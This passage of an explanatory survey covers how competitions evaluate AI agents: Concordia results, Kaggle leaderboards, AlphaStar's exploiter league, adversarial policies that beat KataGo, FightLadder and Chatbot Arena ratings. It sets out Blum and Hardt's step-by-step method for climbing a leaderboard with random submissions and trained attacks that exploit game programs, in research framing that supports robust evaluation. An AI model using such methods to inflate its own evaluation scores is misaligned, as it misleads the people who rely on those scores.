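| rational_agent (reference) | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |
| megamind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |

The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground among the other characters while tracking its own expected profit. Megamind had several "expert" personalities and picked the one that seemed best suited to countering the other characters. Megamind ranked first when playing with the organisers' players but last in the final.

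Only 26 Elo points separated the top five in the first stage. By the Elo formula, the first would do better than the fifth 54% of the time, so their order meant little. In the final, taehun_cgcal finished 128 points ahead of megamind, which means it would do better 68% of the time. Three voting-based methods also ranked taehun_cgcal first in the final, but they ranked megamind fourth. The change in co-players fairly clearly helped taehun_cgcal relative to megamind, but it is less clear that megamind was the worst of the six.

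Recognising copies did not help this time. One team, Secret AIgent, designed its agent to detect clones and cooperate with them, and another, Sherlock, had its agent switch strategy depending on whether likely colluders were present. They came 20th and 23rd of 26. That may be because the scenarios rewarded gains shared with outsiders, or because the small model was bad at following such a plan. Many agents had trouble acting consistently with what they had said.

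Several participants told the organisers that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues give no figures for the drop, but suggest that the agents may have overfit to the public scenarios. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which makes the two sets of scores harder to compare. On the held-out scenarios, the average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the reference agent.

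### Competence or caution

A robot could do well with unfamiliar teammates because it walks, kicks and finds the ball well. These skills are useful on any team, which probably explains much of the correlation between results in drop-in and ordinary football. The judges in the Standard Platform League were supposed to assess teamwork separately from these skills, but in 2013 their ranking of the six teams was close to the ranking by goals. Either the teams with better basic skills were also better at teamwork, or the judges could not tell the two apart.

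A player can also cope with unfamiliar teammates by depending on them as little as possible. UT Austin Villa's 3D players went for the ball if they were closest to it and otherwise waited two metres behind it. They were built to ignore teammates whose reports turned out to be inaccurate. On the Standard Platform team's kickoffs, the robot passed if teammates were in good positions and otherwise kicked the ball deep towards the opponents' goal, which required no help. These rules work tolerably well with almost any teammate, but they would waste the abilities of one that was ready for more elaborate teamwork.

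Caution may have protected Concordia agents from bad outcomes, but it does not seem to account for the best results. Three of the top six agents in the first stage were explicitly cautious, including super_agent and hgyun_loss_aversion, which rated the possible loss from each action and tried to keep it small. But another loss-averse agent came 18th, slightly below the reference agent. Smith and colleagues estimated the abilities behind the scores and found that the best agents differed from the reference agent mainly in persuasion, which means actively changing what others do.

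The unfamiliar teammates in these contests also had much in common. Most 2D football teams had built on the same code. By 2015 the Standard Platform League required a drop-in robot to send messages in the standard format, with its position, its view of the ball and its intended role, before it could play. All the Concordia agents ran on the same language model. A high score with such teammates partly reflects shared habits, and might not carry over to teammates from outside the community.

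## Kaggle: repeated submissions against a visible score

Entrants in a prediction contest all try to match the same hidden answers, such as how much of each product a shop will sell next month. They have no opponents or teammates to adapt to, but an entrant that can submit many times and see a score each time can gradually adapt to the answers, much as StarCraft bots adapted to opponents they played a hundred times.

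Kaggle, founded in 2010 and now owned by Google, is the most widely used platform for such contests. Its main defence is to score entrants on two sets of answers and show them only one score until the contest ends.

### Public and private scores

A company or research group supplies the data and chooses a metric, such as the percentage of correct answers. In the usual format, entrants receive training examples with answers and test examples without them. The organisers split the test examples into public and private sets, usually at random, and do not reveal which examples are in each set.

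Each submission contains predictions for the whole test set, which is split into a public and a private part. Kaggle's server scores both parts but shows only the public score on the leaderboard during the contest. The private scores appear after the deadline and decide the prizes. In one contest about photo quality, 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples counted towards the public score and the other 8,400 towards the private one.

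A team that adapts to the public examples therefore gains nothing on the private ones. It can do worse on them if it chooses a submission that scored well on the public examples by luck over a better one. The public leaderboard may also mislead everyone about who is ahead. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit, partly to reduce this problem.

### Climbing the leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a way to climb a public leaderboard without building a model or even looking at the data. Suppose that every answer is yes or no. A slightly more efficient version of their attack goes as follows:

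1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and submit each one.
2. If a sheet scores below 50%, reverse all its answers, so that a score of 49% becomes 51%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the sheets now give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half instead of reversing them, which wastes about half of the submissions.

If the public part has n questions, a random sheet's score typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√n). The average distance, ignoring direction, is about 0.4/√n. After step 2, each sheet therefore has a probability of about

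1/2 + 0.4/√n

of being right on any given public question. With 4,000 questions that is only 50.6%, but the majority vote adds up many such small advantages. For one question, count +1 for each sheet that is right and −1 for each that is wrong. The total over k sheets averages 0.8k/√n, and chance typically moves it by √k in either direction. The majority is right when the total is positive, so the expected public accuracy is about

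Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. With 700 sheets and 4,000 questions, the total averages about 9, with a standard deviation of 26, and the majority is right 63% of the time.

| Random submissions | 4,000 public questions | 100,000 public questions | Private questions |
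|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| 700 | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 79% | 56% | 50% |

The private accuracy stays at 50% because the public scores carry no information about the private answers. Seven hundred submissions is a lot, but one team made 671 in the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest.

Rounding the scores does little to stop this. Kaggle rounded them to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote, and with 4,000 questions their theorem applies even if each reported score is off by as much as 1.6 percentage points.

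### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed revealing less, using an algorithm called the Ladder, which is unrelated to the ladder format in which entrants play opponents of similar rank. The organiser sets a margin, say 1 percentage point. If a team's new submission lowers its best displayed error rate by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the old one. A team with a displayed error of 20% would still see 20% after a submission with an error of 19.6%, but would see 19% after one with an error of 18.7%.

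This gives the attacker much less information. When a random sheet fails to set a new record, the attacker learns nothing else about its score. Each record also makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker ends up with only a handful of useful sheets.

The guarantee covers any method of choosing submissions, including methods that use all the earlier feedback. With a suitable margin, the displayed error rate is very likely to stay within roughly

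(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the lowest true error rate among the team's submissions so far, up to a constant factor. "True" here means the error rate on unlimited data of the same kind. The proof works by counting. Each change in the displayed score must lower it by about the margin or more, so there can be only a limited number of changes, and therefore a limited number of possible histories of feedback. Blum and Hardt then show that the public data are very unlikely to be misleading about any submission in any of these histories.

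For a contest of moderate size, this guarantee is loose. With 4,000 public questions and 700 submissions, the exact formula limits the error only to about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the bias from the random attack. The Ladder's advantage is that the bound grows slowly. With 70,000 submissions, the bound rises to about 25 points, while on an ordinary leaderboard the random attack would by then get nearly every public question right.

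The method did much better in tests than the guarantee requires. Blum and Hardt used a version that automatically sets the margin to the typical random variation in the difference between two submissions. Under the random attack on 4,000 public labels, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They also reran the photo-quality contest with the Ladder, using 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams. The only change in the top ten of the private ranking was that sixth and eighth place swapped. The original contest had shown little overfitting, so the rerun shows only that the Ladder would have done little harm there.

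The Ladder depends on knowing who is submitting. A person with several accounts gets separate feedback through each, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the public data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which studies other ways to exploit reported scores, recommends the simpler safeguard of basing the final ranking only on test examples that have never contributed to a reported score, as Kaggle already does with the private part of its test set.

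### How much overfitting happens in practice

A model overfits when it matches particular data so closely that it does worse on new data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) looked for overfitting to public scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In these contests, entrants assign examples to categories. Entrants did not see private scores during a contest, so the paper treated a submission's private score as an estimate of its true performance. Public scores that were consistently higher than private scores would be a sign of overfitting.

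They made three increasingly strict comparisons. First, they plotted public against private scores for every submission in each contest. If teams were only fitting the public examples, their public scores would keep rising while their private scores levelled off. In nearly all the contests, the two scores rose together.

They then looked at the top tenth of submissions by public score, where overfitting would do the most damage. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the gap between public and private scores was never more than about 1 percentage point. Two of the four had a noticeable gap, and in one of those the private scores were higher.

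Finally, they tested whether chance could explain the gaps. For each submission in the accuracy contests, they calculated how often a random division of the test set would give a gap at least as large as the real one. Many gaps were larger than chance would likely produce, especially among the top submissions, so there probably was some overfitting. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. They also treated submissions as independent, although many teams use the same software and make similar mistakes.

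Of the 34 contests scored on plain accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not equivalent random samples. The other four had very little data: one had a public part of 90 examples, two had private parts of 209 and 100, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

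These results are consistent with the random attack, which needs many submissions relative to the number of public examples. The most popular of the accuracy contests had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. If each example were a yes-or-no question, a team using 100 random answer sheets in the attack could expect only 50.6% accuracy. Ordinary participants also aren't trying to extract the answers. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

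*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports a more mixed result for an automated version of the problem, in which software tries many settings for a model and keeps whichever scores best. About 60% of the runs showed no harm from this selection, but the rest did.

Rankings can be unreliable even when scores are accurate. When many teams are nearly tied, small random differences between the public and private parts can move a team many places, so Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks. In the photo-quality contest, Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the public leader with each of the next nine submissions. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine were reliably different from the leader.

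### Narrow practices that survive the split

A random split protects against tuning to the public examples, but not against tuning to a peculiarity that both parts of the data share. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Kaggle, describe several cases from the platform in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*.

One was a contest to find simulated alien signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers and left the timestamps in place, so entrants could make predictions from the timestamps alone. The software that created the artificial signals also used 16-bit numbers, while the real background used 32-bit ones. The resulting tiny difference in the averages was enough to separate files with a signal from files without one. A program that relied on either clue could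 score well on both leaderboards but would be useless to an astronomer.

In an earthquake contest, a few teams gained an advantage from a research paper that described the test data. Some teams have cheated. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Kaggle disqualified the winner of a $10,000 contest for obtaining test data from a pet adoption website and concealing it.

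Sculley and colleagues argue that contests are nevertheless good at exposing leaks, because thousands of people look for any advantage and tend to discuss what they find. That seems right for accidental leaks like the timestamps, but it is less reassuring when a team hides its source, as the pet adoption winner did.

Teams can also win with systems that few people would want to run. An ensemble combines the predictions of many models, which usually improves accuracy a little because the models make different mistakes. According to NVIDIA, the first-place entry in a 2026 Kaggle contest combined 150 models chosen from 850. The models were arranged in four levels, with later levels learning how to combine the predictions of earlier ones. The entrant used language-model agents to build them. Such an ensemble is not necessarily brittle, and it may well predict new data of the same kind better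 than any single model in it. But a contest that scores only accuracy does not reward a team for getting almost the same result with one model.

Tuning to a single metric can be more fragile, as in the M5 contest, where entrants forecast daily sales of Walmart products over 28 days. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a fixed number, typically between 1.02 and 1.05. These "magic multipliers" improved the public score. The private score covered a later period, in June 2016. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, so the teams expected them to rise again, but they did not. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, while some teams that had avoided multipliers rose 1,000 to 5,000 places.

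The multiplier was a reasonable guess about June, but it didn't help the models predict which products would sell. The weakness showed in M5 only because the organisers split the data by time. If they had split a single month's sales at random, the same multiplier would have helped in both parts.

Across all Kaggle contests, Bönisch and Losaria find that public and private scores differ by an average of 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. This difference includes random variation and real changes between the two sets of data, as well as overfitting.

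Some winning methods do carry over to new problems. Sculley and colleagues cite a contest to predict how quickly the RNA in vaccines breaks down. In four weeks, entrants improved on the best previous predictions by 25%. The organisers later confirmed that the methods worked on much longer RNA molecules than any in the contest.

### Simulation contests

Kaggle also hosts contests in which programs play games against one another. (Its Game Arena, where language models compete, is a separate project.) Entrants upload programs to an ongoing ladder, and a program's rating can change when a rival uploads a better one.

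Lux AI Season 3, an official NeurIPS 2024 contest, worked this way. Two programs each controlled a fleet of spaceships on a map they could only partly see. According to the Lux AI Challenge instructions, a new program first played a copy of itself, to check that it ran properly, and then joined the pool of opponents.

The ladder ranked programs with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft uses to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and treats two players as a good match if they are likely to draw. Tracking uncertainty helps with newcomers, whose skill is not yet clear. But TrueSkill still represents skill as a single number, so it handles cycles poorly, as Elo does.

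The organisers tried to make the game itself reward adaptation. In *Lux AI Season 3*, Tao, Kumar and colleagues describe a series of five games between the same two programs, with rules the programs must discover as they play. The map and the hidden settings stay the same throughout a series, so a good program might sacrifice the first game to explore, then use what it learned to win the others. A plan tuned to one version of the game should do poorly, because the settings change from one series to the next.

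It is unclear how well this worked. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes existing learning programs for the Lux contests as mostly treating each match separately or relying on improvised rules. But the paper promotes its own alternative, and many Lux entrants wrote their programs by hand.

Hardware limits can also determine which methods do well. In another Kaggle simulation contest, programs played Twenty Questions, asking yes-or-no questions to guess a secret word. *A Kaggle Competition Approach with Large Language Models*, a participant's account, lists a limit of 60 seconds a round, plus some reserve time, and a single modest graphics processor. The participant used only a small language model with 8 billion parameters and did not finish among the leaders. Most of the top entries also used other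 techniques, including word statistics. These choices made sense for that contest, but we can learn little from them about how well a language model can reason its way to an answer.

### Stricter hidden tests

Language models make it harder to keep test data hidden, because the answers may be in their training data. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet.

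One response is to have entrants submit their code instead of its answers. Kaggle then runs the code on hidden data without a network connection. The Stanford AIMS laboratory used a similar method on another platform for a contest that ran from September to November 2026. Entrants' programs predicted whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. The organisers never released the test data and planned to review the leading submissions by hand.

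Other contests score entries against answers that do not exist when entries close. The 1,625 teams in CAFA 5 predicted the functions of proteins, and months later the organisers scored the predictions against functions that laboratories had published in the meantime. The Konwinski Prize froze its entries for three months and then tested them on software problems reported during that time.

The trading firm Optiver used this approach for a contest on predicting the closing prices of stocks. Public scores steadily approached perfection, while private scores, based on real prices from after the deadline, varied more and improved only very gradually. Bönisch and Losaria rightly see this as a warning about fixed test sets, though a change in the market could explain part of the gap.

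Organisers can also write new problems, as the AI Mathematical Olympiad does for each contest. Models can't have memorised the answers to these, but hidden problems become a less reliable test if the organisers keep reporting scores on them. By 2024, the organisers of a contest based on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged that this created a risk of overfitting.

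Even unseen puzzles can be of a familiar kind. NVIDIA describes how the team that won a later contest, on ARC-AGI-2, generated a large collection of practice puzzles in the same style. Its system, a small and inexpensive ensemble, also trained briefly on the few examples that came with each test puzzle. It outperformed much larger systems and could solve new puzzles, but only in a format its makers had thoroughly prepared it for.

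The 2026 contest, on ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small video games and kept some of the games hidden. Players have to work out the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that the leading entry at the end of June used a small open-source language model that played by writing and running code.

Compute limits rule out some of the most unwieldy entries. In the NeuroGolf Championship, all 400 tasks had to run within 30 minutes, so an accurate but slow solution was useless. Ensembles were still useful. Godel Technologies, whose employee took part, says one team improved its score by combining its members' separate solutions. The organisers disqualified about 100 of roughly 3,000 teams when they checked the entries.

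## Go and StarCraft II: opponents trained to find a weakness

A game-playing program can have a serious weakness that no ordinary opponent exploits. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human, but researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of their games with a single trick. That opponent was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. Three years earlier, DeepMind had used opponents trained to find weaknesses when developing AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program.

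### How self-play can go in circles

Both programs learned mainly by playing copies of themselves. This self-play gives a program an endless supply of opponents at its own level, but it can fail in games where strategies beat each other in a cycle. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program currently throws rock. Training against a copy of itself teaches it to throw paper, the next round teaches it to throw scissors, and the one after that brings it back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so the program seems to improve steadily while it repeats the same three strategies.

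One solution is fictitious self-play, which trains each new version against all earlier versions, weighted equally. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of versions approaches a Nash equilibrium if each new version is a best response to the mixture. But the program spends much of its time playing old versions it already beats almost every time.

### AlphaStar's league

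In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how AlphaStar combined the two methods and added opponents trained only to find weaknesses. Each agent first learned to imitate people by training on 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then trained 12 agents side by side for 44 days, four for each of the game's three races. The system regularly saved frozen copies of them, which produced a league of almost 900 players.

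| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | current main agents and past players of all types | never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | main agents | after every saved copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | past players of all types | 25% chance after a saved copy |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to be good at StarCraft. Main exploiters looked for strategies that beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league. An exploiter saved a copy of itself when it beat all its targets in more than 70% of games or ran out of time, even if its strategy would lose to everyone else. The resets encouraged exploiters to look for a different attack next time.

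Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents, as in ordinary self-play. Another 50% were against frozen players from the whole league, and the last 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. When choosing among frozen players, the system gave each one a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where x is the main agent's chance of beating that player and p is a positive constant. With p = 2, players that the agent beats 10%, 50% and 90% of the time get weights of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, so about three quarters of the games among these three are against the hardest one. Under equal weighting, a main agent could almost ignore a single successful exploiter among hundreds of other players. Vinyals and colleagues wanted it to learn to beat everyone instead of just raising its average.

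Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* gives an example of what AlphaStar learned from this training. Players often protect a base with a wall of buildings that has a small gap, and AlphaStar learned to plug the gap with a single unit. Vinyals credited the training in general, but especially the exploiters.

### What the exploiters added

To measure the effect of the exploiters, DeepMind ran shorter training runs on one map, with one race:

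| League | Elo of main agents | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

The last column comes from matching populations against each other, with each side using its players in the best proportions it can find. A higher score means the league is harder to exploit. Adding each kind of exploiter improved both measures, though the Elo figures may overstate the full league's strength. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters and 20 main agents from another run of the full league, so agents trained in such a league had practised against similar players.

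A second experiment used only main agents and compared ways of choosing their opponents. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1519, and an even mixture of self-play and games weighted towards hard opponents reached 1540. DeepMind also measured forgetting by recording each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that beat it most often. This win rate averaged 46% for plain self-play and 71% for the mixture, so plain self-play forgot much more despite its similar Elo. Fictitious self-play with equal weights forgot little, with a win rate of about 70%, but its Elo was only 1143.

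Counting only win rates of at least 70%, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles of three agents in the finished league that included an exploiter, and only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The league had more exploiters than main agents, but not enough to explain the difference. The main agents had mostly stopped cycling between strategies, while the exploiters kept finding narrow ones. Main exploiters also became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit.

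AlphaStar then played people on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study its games and prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore did not measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play. Even so, recordings of the games show top players winning easily with unusual strategies, such as building cannons next to AlphaStar's base.

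This kind of training also takes a lot of time and computing power. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI processors throughout the 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that in an attempt to reproduce the league, a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days.

### KataGo and the encircled group

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

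Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker in much the same way as KataGo was trained, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of copies of itself and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but could not read its weights. An untrained attacker would learn little from losing every game to KataGo, so it started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

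The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search, after only 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo. The team stopped this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and then trained a second attacker against the patched program. Its method was as follows:

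1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring at once.

KataGo could usually save its ring by capturing the small group inside it, which is easy even for an amateur. But its network evaluated rings very inaccurately, typically giving KataGo a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the ring was captured.

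| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The team also picked five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake and gave it a billion visits to find a better move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

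The attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, and a team member who was new to Go beat it. The results therefore form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and human amateurs beat the attacker.

An ordinary contest would hardly penalise KataGo for this weakness. If KataGo won 99% of its games against each of 99 opponents, adding the attacker to the round robin would lower its average only to 98%. The run-off rule would not help either, because the attacker loses to nearly everyone else and would be eliminated early.

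People could learn the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest on the server. The expert also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness. Without retraining, the original attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the method to beat several more.

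### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added training games that started from positions where the attack was under way, at first 0.08% of the total. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version that used just 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. It still relied on rings but built them slightly differently.

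Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

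| Defence | Defender's visits | Won by new attacker | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage looks odd because the transformer had the equivalent of only 563 days of training on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41,000 for the May 2024 version of KataGo. The transformer's attacker had 2,632 days, but 2,223 of those were spent training the original attacker, which it started from.

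All the attackers in the table used rings. Another attacker found a different mistake in the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, after 6% as much training as KataGo.

The defences had some effect, since the new attackers won less often against the two defended versions of KataGo than the original attacker had against the undefended one. Defending against a known attack also took fairly little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, and each defender learned to beat all the earlier attackers. But the defenders did not generalise well to rings with a different size or a different group inside, although a person would see these as the same problem.

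Making KataGo more robust also made it weaker against the original program. In games at 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of the time against the version that had gone through nine rounds of defence, so a contest between the two would rank the less protected program first.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the main cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring. That is plausible, but another group's results suggest it is not the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. In a test based on 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network. Such rings are probably rare in human games too, so neither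 kind of training would give a network many examples of them.

Their other network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, cut the attack's success rate to 24%. But that attack had been trained against KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a new attacker trained against the mixed network might do much better.

None of these tests covers the latest versions of KataGo. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the KataGo project released another strong network in March 2026.

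### What a trained attacker can prove

A successful attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability, as local best response does in poker, but a failed attack proves much less. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers stalled at a 4% win rate against the program with nine rounds of defence when that program used 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 59% under the same conditions. It had practised on all the earlier defenders in the nine-round experiment and had about five times as much training. Testing with only the first attacker might have made the program seem nearly safe.

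The result therefore means little without a measure of how much computation the attacker used. Anyone with enough computing power could train a stronger Go program, which would beat KataGo without revealing any particular flaw. Even an exact copy of a program wins half its games against the original. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while searching no more than its target does. In practice, researchers can find only an upper limit for this figure, because someone may later discover an attack that needs less computation.

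An attacker's access to its opponent also matters. Wang and colleagues' attacker could query KataGo's network without limit, and KataGo did not learn between games. Contest entrants rarely have such an advantage, though the AIIDE StarCraft contest came close by publishing the source code of bots that it later re-entered. But an attacker may need this access only once. The Go expert beat the program on the public server without access to its network, using a method that the attacker had found by practising on KataGo.

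### FightLadder

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of test into a benchmark. It reports each agent's Elo rating alongside how well trained attackers do against that agent. It uses old two-player fighting games, which need far less computing power than StarCraft II. In the main experiment, agents played Street Fighter from screen images, with the same character on both sides. Li and colleagues trained the agents with five methods, including PSRO, which repeatedly adds a new agent trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones, and a smaller version of AlphaStar's league. They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an attacker against it, using the same learning algorithm for every attacker.

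| Training method | Best Elo (left / right side) | Games won by attacker (against left / right side) |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |

By the Elo formula, the league's best left-hand agent should beat the right-hand agent from independent learning about 95% of the time. Yet the trained attackers beat both agents almost equally often, 94% and 91% of the time. The ratings reflect a large difference in strength among these agents, but they are almost useless for predicting how the agents would fare against an opponent looking for their weaknesses. People also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right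 moment.

League training did less to prevent exploitation here than in AlphaStar's experiments, but the two tests are not directly comparable. AlphaStar had far more computing power and learned from human games, while Li and colleagues deliberately used no human examples. Their attackers also trained until they stopped improving, by which point they beat every agent at least 88% of the time. Win rates this close to 100% barely distinguish a fragile agent from a somewhat sturdier one. Reporting how much training each attacker needed to reach, say, a 50% win rate would probably reveal more.

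## Chatbot Arena: rankings from human votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, the person who asked the question decides which of two answers is better, whereas in Go the rules determine the winner. LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, opened the site in May 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. By June 2026, its paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

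### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both, then picks the better one or calls a tie. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's operators, a vote does not count if the conversation reveals a model's identity.

The operators first used Elo ratings. According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), they later switched to the Bradley–Terry method, which can compare two models that have never faced each other as long as enough shared opponents link them. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), a tie counts as half a win for each side, and because votes determine only the differences between ratings, the operators fixed Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 and rated the other models relative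 to it. If one model leads another by 10 points, voters would prefer it only about 51.4% of the time.

Some models appear in far more battles than others. Since July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the fit has given less weight to the most frequent battles, which brings the ranking closer to that of a round robin. Arena also shows a range of possible ranks for each model. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above that model's. The worst rank also counts every other model whose interval overlaps that model's.

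### What a vote rewards

A vote is good evidence of what the voter liked but weaker evidence of accuracy, because people often ask questions they can't answer themselves, and a confident wrong answer can win. The sample of voters and questions is also skewed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the site's users are disproportionately software developers, and that a limit of 12,000 characters per prompt ruled out long documents. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

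Presentation matters too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method called style control to separate it from content. The method adds four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry fit: their length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the operators calculate

(x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B)

where x_A and x_B are, for example, the lengths of the two answers. Lengths of 500 and 520 thus count as nearly equal (a difference of 0.02), while 20 and 40 count as very different (0.33). After rescaling these numbers, they fit

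log-odds that A wins = a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, the z's are the four differences in style, and the g's measure how much each difference sways voters. The strengths then estimate how the models would do if their answers looked alike in these four respects.

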